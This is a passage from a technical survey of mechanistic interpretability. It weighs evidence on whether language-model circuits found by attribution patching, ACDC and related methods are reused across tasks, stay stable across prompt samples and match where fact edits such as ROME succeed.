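| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
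| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, mostly the same heads and blocks recur across prompts, but ablating a task's own circuit damages that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. Few neurons recur, but those that do matter much more for their own task than for others. The neuron reuse of 3.9% is above chance, because if each prompt's top 10% were random, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 such sets.

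The gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence about heads and blocks in general than it seems, because ablating the circuits removes so much of the model. For addition, EAP-IG selected all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and about 24 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing that many blocks would probably break any ability, so such a set could hardly be specific to addition. With $K$ at 1%, which selects 3 to 12 components per prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

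The random control is also hard to apply to these circuits, because when a circuit contains nearly all the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to build a random set of the same types. The necessity scores for heads and blocks may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads.

The neuron circuits are a much smaller share of the model, which could explain some of the difference in specificity. In Gemma-2-2B, they contain about 1% of the neurons on average, while the circuits of heads and blocks contain about 10% of those components. When Li and Subramani raised $K$ from 10% to 30%, the gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. That is still far from zero, so circuit size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

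Neuron circuits also vary in size between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for ARC's challenge questions has about 170 neurons, and the circuit for colour questions has about 6,900. This variation makes the gap for any single task hard to interpret, but the average over tasks is more reliable, for the same reason as in the addition and translation example.

### Exceptions, features and shared heads

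Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification leaves accuracy unchanged, so the circuit is neither necessary nor specific. Li and Subramani found a possible reason when they repeated the experiment on learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 features that recur across these prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but each prompt's own set has over 1,000 features, so some of the difference may be due to its size.

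When Li and Subramani tested circuits made of heads and blocks, only addition had a part that was largely specific to it. They kept the components that appear on every prompt for a task, then split each pair of circuits into a shared part and a part exclusive to each task. Ablating the part exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, ablating the exclusive part harmed unrelated tasks about as much as its own, or more. In the Llama models, almost every addition prompt's set includes all 28 MLP blocks, while the other tasks' sets leave some out. The part exclusive to addition therefore presumably contains MLP blocks that addition needs more than the other tasks do. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that most MLP blocks in Llama3-8B have some effect on arithmetic.

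Learned features behaved much like neurons and lacked the consistency of blocks. Their average reuse in Gemma-2-2B was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, though the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units. A dictionary four times as large didn't improve reuse on the three tasks tested.

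In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Li and Subramani examined what the heads attend to on 16 prompts per task. Head 10 in layer 4 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing to look up. Head 18 in layer 15 attends to the tokens the task depends on, such as the digits in sums, the true and false values in logic, and the names in indirect object identification. Head 21 in layer 9 attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These patterns suggest general functions, but attention doesn't show what a head contributes to the answer, and nobody has yet determined what the 14 MLP blocks do.

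The two scoring methods often disagree about which components matter. Their scores for heads and blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For a given task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. At the level of neurons, the overlap between the two methods was 0.16. Some of this disagreement may come from the direction of patching, because Li and Subramani took the relevance-patching gradients on the contrast prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the two prompts. Even so, a researcher who names a head as part of "the" circuit for a task should at least check whether another scoring method selects it.

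### Running one task with another task's circuit

Ablating a circuit shows how much performance on a task drops. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task performs another. The test takes only the list of edges from the first task and uses the second task's prompts and replacement activations.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested whether models separate language from arithmetic. They chose ten tasks that vary the wording and the required ability separately. For example, one task asks for the result of "2 * 12 + 3", and another asks for the same expression in words. In five models, they scored edges with EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs per task and kept the highest-scoring 2.5%.

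The table shows cross-task faithfulness for seven of the tasks in Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task it is tested on. In "first step", the model has to say which part of a sum to calculate first. In "head word", it has to give the central word of the most deeply nested phrase in a short sentence.

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | First step | Head word | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
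|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| First step | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Head word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
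| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are practically interchangeable, so the required ability matters more than the vocabulary. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, but in this model the separation is clear in only one direction. The arithmetic circuits are useless for verb agreement, while the verb agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. In Gemma-2-2B it scores only 0.02. The matrix has no row for a random circuit of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.24 reflects shared arithmetic and how much any circuit would recover.

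Spelling out a sum is also less separate from calculating it than one would expect. The spelling circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits, which is 80% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The spelling circuit may score this high because 2.5% of the edges is more than spelling needs. When Kisako and colleagues instead kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks.

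The main experiments score only the first token of each answer. When the model has to find the first step of "6 + 2 * 5", the right answer is "2 * 5" and the contrast prompt's answer is "6 * 2", so a circuit only has to prefer 2 to 6. For four tasks with longer answers, Kisako and colleagues tested the same circuits again on the whole answer. If $y$ is the right answer and $y'$ is the contrast prompt's answer, with $|y|$ and $|y'|$ tokens, the new metric is

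$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y'|}\log p(y' \mid x).$$

Scoring whole answers instead of first tokens hardly changed the results for sums in words. On the first step of a sum, however, the circuits for verb agreement and pronoun gender did worse, so first-token scoring had made arithmetic and language look less separate than they are. The circuits still came from first-token scores, so the test doesn't show what a search using whole answers would find.

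Counting the edges that two circuits share gives a different result from measuring cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task. Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five that need reasoning or knowledge. The median overlap between circuits for two form tasks was 0.15, only slightly more than the 0.11 between circuits for tasks from different groups. But circuits for form tasks performed other form tasks better than they performed reasoning tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few influential edges support several tasks, and that counting edges equally underweights them.

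Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The verb agreement circuits in Hanna and colleagues' study contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuits for questions about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, their overlap would be about 0.24.

### Neurons for Chinese and for English

Conclusions about specificity can also depend on how the researcher ranks components. The audit *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. It ranked neurons by the average size of activation times gradient, ablated the top fraction, and measured the change in loss on new sentences in both languages. As a control, it ablated random sets of the same size.

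Removing the neurons selected for Chinese harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while removing those selected for English harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The researchers then ranked neurons in nine models by the difference in activation between the languages, and the Chinese and English neurons selected this way were specific in seven models each. These equal counts are closer to no asymmetry than to the reversal the audit describes.

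The first result may simply reflect that Chinese is more fragile in many of these models. If almost any damage raises the loss on Chinese more than on English, only the Chinese neurons will look specific. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons harmed Chinese more than English. The random control may not reveal this fragility, because removing a small random set probably does little damage in either language.

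Summing the two differences, as in the example with addition and translation, cancels this fragility if the effects are additive. The combined score was significantly positive in all 17 models, which is good evidence that the method found some language-specific neurons, even in models where the English half of the test failed. But each test used only 12 sentences per language, and the audit checked the second ranking in only about half the models.

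### General machinery or an imprecise method

When two tasks' circuits overlap, the scoring method may have picked components that matter for every task, or the model may perform both tasks in the same way. Li and Subramani take both possibilities seriously. A model that reuses the same operations may generalise better, so overlap doesn't necessarily mean the search failed.

Some of the evidence suggests that the same components recur for reasons other than a working mechanism for the task. The analysis was repeated on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved at different stages of its training. The heads and blocks were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens of a run of about four trillion, when the model was still close to chance on addition, the colour questions and ARC. The model couldn't yet add, so a working addition mechanism can't explain why the same components recurred on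 addition prompts at that stage.

The best early evidence for real reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification and for questions about coloured objects. In the first task the model has to pick a name from earlier in the text, and in the second a colour. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, including the heads that detect repeated words and those that copy the answer. The comparison counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't explain the overlap, as they might in Li and Subramani's circuits. But in GPT-2 Small, the Greater-Than circuit shares essentially no heads with the one for indirect object identification.

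Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the heads work together in the same way on both tasks. On names, inhibition heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the wrong name, but on colours they give no useful signal, and the model answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. The researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The intervention used knowledge of the right answer, so the model couldn't reach this accuracy alone. But the copying heads' response is strong evidence of a mechanism that works on both kinds of input.

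Two tasks can also share components because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this possibility about its own experiments, in which attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads could have been combining evidence or just preparing an answer in that format.

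*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons important for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The overlap between the three sets was highest for a small group of top neurons and fell as the sets grew. The paper argues that if the neurons were generic, overlap would have risen steadily instead. This argument isn't convincing on its own, because neurons that every prompt depends on could also be at the top of all three rankings. Including an unrelated task in the comparison would help rule this out.

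A stronger argument for reuse is that it can predict when a model will succeed. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They used attribution patching to select the top 1% of neurons for each format, then measured how much the neurons for each language overlapped with those for digits. The overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, so the languages ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy.

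Models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, these estimates are imprecise.

Noise could explain some of the relationship. If a model mostly guesses in Italian, its attribution scores for Italian will be erratic, and the overlap will be low whatever mechanism the model uses. de Varda and colleagues therefore also compared individual sums, adding up the attribution scores of the neurons selected on digits for each one. The model almost always got the verbal sum wrong when this total was low, and did better but could still fail when it was high. On Llama-3.1-8B, the total predicted correct answers in English about as well as the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction did, and it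 added information beyond that uncertainty.

Neurons selected on digit sums that the models got wrong didn't predict success in the other formats, which is evidence against the idea that any set of generally important neurons would predict it. A more direct test would be to add up the scores of neurons selected for an unrelated task, such as verb agreement. If those scores predicted correct sums equally well, the shared neurons would probably reflect general processing rather than arithmetic.

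## Testing whether the same set is found again

Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 0.15 between the circuits for two language tasks. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same task overlap. Researchers usually run a search once, on one sample of prompts, and report the circuit it returns. If another sample would have given a different circuit, some of the apparent difference between tasks is noise. Measures of consistency across prompts don't test for this, because they compare prompts within one search.

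*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the ranking as a statistical estimate. The researcher wants each component's average effect over all prompts that need the capability, but can only average over a sample. The selected set therefore depends partly on which prompts were sampled.

### The spread of importance scores

Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, one prompt at a time. For each edge, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its effect across prompts divided by the size of its average effect. The CV was often about 0.5. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this spread comes from real differences between prompt pairs. The CV was often above 1 with EAP, which estimates the same effects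 from gradients.

The average can be reliable even when the spread is wide. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the average, as a share of the average, is $\text{CV}/\sqrt{n}$. For a CV of 1, that is 10% with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. A 3% error is small enough to distinguish an edge that scores 0.10 from one that scores 0.05, but not 0.050 from 0.049. GPT-2 Small has over 32,000 edges, so many probably score close to the cutoff, and these can easily move in or out of the circuit when the sample changes.

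### Circuits from repeated samples

Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole searches with EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, verb agreement and the sentences about how long a war lasted. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

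| Prompts used for each new search | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased (no verb agreement) | 0.799 | 15% |

The first row is surprising because resampled sets share many prompts and should give more similar circuits than new prompts do. But the circuits also differed in quality. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 66% with resampled prompts and 15% with new ones. The original and new prompt sets probably differed in some other way, such as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

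Many of the circuits were also very small. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing the scoring method lowered the overlap with a typical circuit for indirect object identification to 0.071. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one, which gives 1/14. Both disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the model's behavior. Verb agreement circuits in GPT-2 Small had an overlap of 1.00, apparently because each contained the same single edge.

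Other studies found much more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three searches on different samples, in each of four models. *CircuitKIT* reports 0.80 to 0.92 for circuits made of heads and blocks. However, large circuits overlap a lot by chance. If two random sets each contain a share $p$ of the model, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.54 for sets containing 70% of the model and 0.015 for sets containing 3%.

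Better scoring can also reduce the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG combines gradients and activations. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ of $K$ steps from the contrast input to the target input, and $g^k$ the gradient at that point. The old and new scores are

$$s_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

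Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and then stays there. The gradient is 2 while the activation rises and 0 afterwards, so the activation raises the metric by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1, which gives 1. The new score weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step, which gives 2. Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and they were about as faithful.

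Repeated searches also find more similar sets when they use more data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, reports that the overlap rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images.

### Families of prompts

Larger samples reduce noise, but they can't produce a single stable circuit if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly raise the right answer's score and works backwards through the attention heads:

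1. Take a head that attends from one token to another, and split the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the contributions of earlier components.
2. Split each contribution along the directions that the head's attention weights respond to. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal increases the head's attention, and remove the strongest signals until the attention falls below a threshold.
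4. Add the removed signals to the circuit, and repeat for the heads that produced them.

They applied this to indirect object prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into more, smaller families that corresponded to the wording. Haklay and colleagues split their prompts by name order because their schemas required a fixed order, but the split also matches a difference in how GPT-2 Small works.

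The two families in GPT-2 Small share many components, including head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, but the signals that reach this head differ between the families. When the right name is the second of the two, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general signals about sentence structure. A list of heads would not show this difference. The labels are only suggestive, though, and 37% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had no label that passed a statistical test.

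Franco and colleagues represent each of the two families by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that family. Averaging the two families could produce a circuit that describes neither.

Wu and colleagues found a similar division for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. Circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. But their evidence for separate mechanisms is mostly structural, and circuits with different edges may still do the same thing.

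### Several circuits that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, 85 different circuits gave the right answer every time when everything outside the circuit was removed.

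They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. One reason is that XOR (exclusive or) has several equivalent descriptions. For example, "either input but not both" means the same as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 it found may differ only by an unnecessary connection. The median number of interpreted circuits grew with network size, from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

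Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find one circuit for indirect object identification, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

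This is good evidence that more than one circuit can pass a faithfulness test, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses both. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though over 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. The training also rewarded this fall in accuracy, so it can't serve as an independent check.

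### One copying task and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether structurally different circuits do different things. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again. In the contrast prompt, other random words replace the repetition. The words came from one of four bands, set by how often words occur in the models' training text and matched for word length. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on three samples per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. This gave 75 circuits and took about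 736 GPU hours.

Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero. In models with more than 70 million weights, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

They also differed in structure. The table gives the overlap between circuits from the same band and from different bands. It also shows how much accuracy rose, in percentage points, when the researchers added edges from one band's circuit to the edges common to all five conditions.

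| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on that band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the added edges helped other bands almost as much as their own. The ratio of the two gains, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call transfer efficiency, ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Someone comparing only the edges could therefore wrongly conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently. The researchers call this mismatch between the edges and their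 effects "phantom specialization".

They describe the added edges as unique to one band, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. In all five models, adding these edges closes the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit on that band, yet they also report that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges may have included all of the circuit's edges other than the common ones. The table would then show that whole circuits transfer well, which still supports the main conclusion.

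The edges shared across conditions give clearer evidence. Those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million weights. Keeping only the edges found in all five was too strict, and recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This smaller set was still rich in heads that researchers already associate with copying. These include heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it.

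Most of the remaining edges seem to have been selected by chance. Of the edges unique to one band, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of the three searches. Most of them also fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size in a separate EAP-IG ranking. Circuits from different samples of the same band worked about equally well on each other's prompts, even in Pythia-1.4B, where only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches.

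In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In models with more than 70 million weights, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Some differences between the bands remain. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The models' answers also settled in later layers when the words were rare. Using average activations as the replacement lowered transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B to 66%, although the difference between bands was not significant.

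A smaller replication on verb agreement also found broad transfer, with efficiencies of 94% to 99% across three bands. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger in this replication, and the imbalance in transfer reversed in four of the five models, which fits the explanation based on size. Both tasks have simple rules, so the result may not hold for abilities such as coding, where rare and common inputs could need different knowledge.

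### A task that really has two mechanisms

Finding no difference means little if the tests can't detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt determined which applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

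Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the models used different components for each rule. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers harmed copying but not memory, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers harmed memory but not copying.

They then ran the same search and tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Each circuit was almost perfect on its own rule but averaged 57.7% accuracy on the other, where the only two options were the correct answer and the answer given by the circuit's own rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other, giving a transfer efficiency of about −6%.

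The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a large model could be much more entangled, and this control doesn't show that the tests would separate them.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit may contain the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output and C receives a replacement. In source-level evaluation, A's normal output reaches both B and C, because A has at least one edge in the circuit. The circuit's score then includes the effect of the edge from A to C, which the circuit doesn't contain.

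The difference can be very large. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, both ways. Its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. From the 97% figure alone, the strict core would appear to be almost the whole mechanism.

Source-level evaluation suits claims about which heads and blocks matter, since a head includes all its outgoing connections. It is misleading when a researcher reports a short list of edges or compares circuits by their edges, because two circuits with different edges but the same source components get identical scores.

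### Repeating the search

The simplest precaution is to repeat the search on new samples and report how much the circuits overlap, along with the overlap expected for random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion or more weights. Keeping only the edges found in most searches removes many that were selected by chance. It can also remove redundant routes when different searches pick different ones, so the combined circuit needs its own faithfulness test.

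Repeating a search with the same settings can't show which edges were selected because of those settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) therefore runs searches with different settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear in the resulting circuits. These frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

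Before calling two circuits different mechanisms, a researcher should test each on the other's inputs. Suppose the circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words share only 20% of their edges. If each works well on both kinds of sum, the low overlap is no reason to think the model adds in two ways. If each fails on the other kind, separate mechanisms become much more plausible. If only one transfers, the reason may be that it is larger, so the researcher should repeat the test with circuits of equal size. Even good transfer in both directions doesn't rule out separate mechanisms, because a large circuit can contain two, as Rai and colleagues found when they mixed addition with questions about boxes.

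## Editing or training only the selected components

Most of the tests so far change activations while the model runs, but researchers can also change the weights. If a few components hold a capability, editing or retraining only those components should change the capability and little else. But a successful edit is weaker evidence of where something is in the model than it seems. Researchers first found this when editing facts stored in models.

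### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and an editing method called ROME in 2022. Causal tracing is denoising in which random noise corrupts the subject of the prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", where the answer is "France". On average, the effects were largest in the earlier MLP layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J. It makes a small change to the matrix that produces the MLP block's output, so that the subject leads to a new answer.

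The average hides large differences between facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many of them appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location mattered for editing, ROME should work best on facts that tracing places in the layer it edits. To test this, they compared each fact's tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, which they measured by the rewrite score,

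$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits to that layer worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing suggested were stored there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

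These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. In further experiments, where scores varied more, they tried four editing methods and five goals, such as making the model forget the right answer or give it more confidently. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles tracing itself.

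The residual stream may explain why a component can matter for producing an answer without being the best place to change it. For example, if a block in layer 17 raises the score of "France" by 4, an edit in layer 6 or layer 22 that raises the score of "Italy" by 6 can change the answer while the block in layer 17 works as before. Hase and colleagues call this overriding. They were surprised that edits worked in so many layers, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

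A component may also be essential for a fact but a poor place to edit, because many other tasks use it or because a backup component restores the old answer. An edit that works at the selected place is not enough to confirm the location. The researcher also has to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts, whole layers and models with up to six billion weights, so their result doesn't rule out a closer link between location and editing success for abilities or for individual neurons.

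### Neurons common to a dataset

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that abilities can be localised even though single facts can't. They first tested three existing methods, which had located facts in a few neurons, in whole layers or in a circuit. A fact's location shouldn't depend on its wording, so they gave GPT-J five versions of each of 1,000 facts, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". The components located for two versions of the same fact overlapped on average by 37.3% for neurons, 32.7% for the top three layers and 7.2% for circuits.

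They also repeated the methods' original checks, adding controls. Doubling the activations of a fact's neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of facts, but doubling those of random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting the fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of facts, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. Editing other layers worked about as well as editing the one ROME uses. The circuits alone recalled only 12.3% of the facts.

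This is good evidence that the three methods are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that facts have no location. The neuron method picked about 15 neurons per fact from hundreds of thousands, so two random sets would almost never overlap. Two random sets of three layers out of 28 would overlap by about 11% on average. The checks on neurons also counted only whether the probability rose or fell, not by how much.

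Huang and colleagues then looked for neurons shared across many prompts. They wrote 1,000 pairs in which one prompt asks for the answer to a sum and the other asks for Python code for the same sum. The two prompts in a pair shared 15.6% of their selected neurons. The overlap was 7.3% across all the prompts asking for answers and 8.6% across all those asking for code. The last two figures use a much stricter test than the first, because a neuron counts only if the method selects it on all 1,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues took these overlaps as a sign that a shared ability might be easier to locate than a fact.

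Their method for finding these commonality neurons averages an integrated-gradients score over a dataset. If $a_m$ is a neuron's activation when the model predicts the $m$-th token of the answer $y$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{S}\sum_{k=0}^{S} \frac{\partial P(y_m)}{\partial a_m}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{S}a_m}\right],$$

with $S = 19$, so the gradient comes from 20 points between zero and the real activation. They keep a neuron if its score differs from the average by more than six times the spread of the scores. They write this spread as the variance, but presumably mean the standard deviation, because scores this small have a tiny variance and almost every neuron would pass.

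On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the method selected nearly the same neurons in Llama2-7B from two halves of the data. The two sets overlapped by 96.42%, although each held only about 0.14% of the MLP neurons, or roughly 500. But the method uses no contrast prompts, so neurons that are necessary for processing any text would also recur in both halves.

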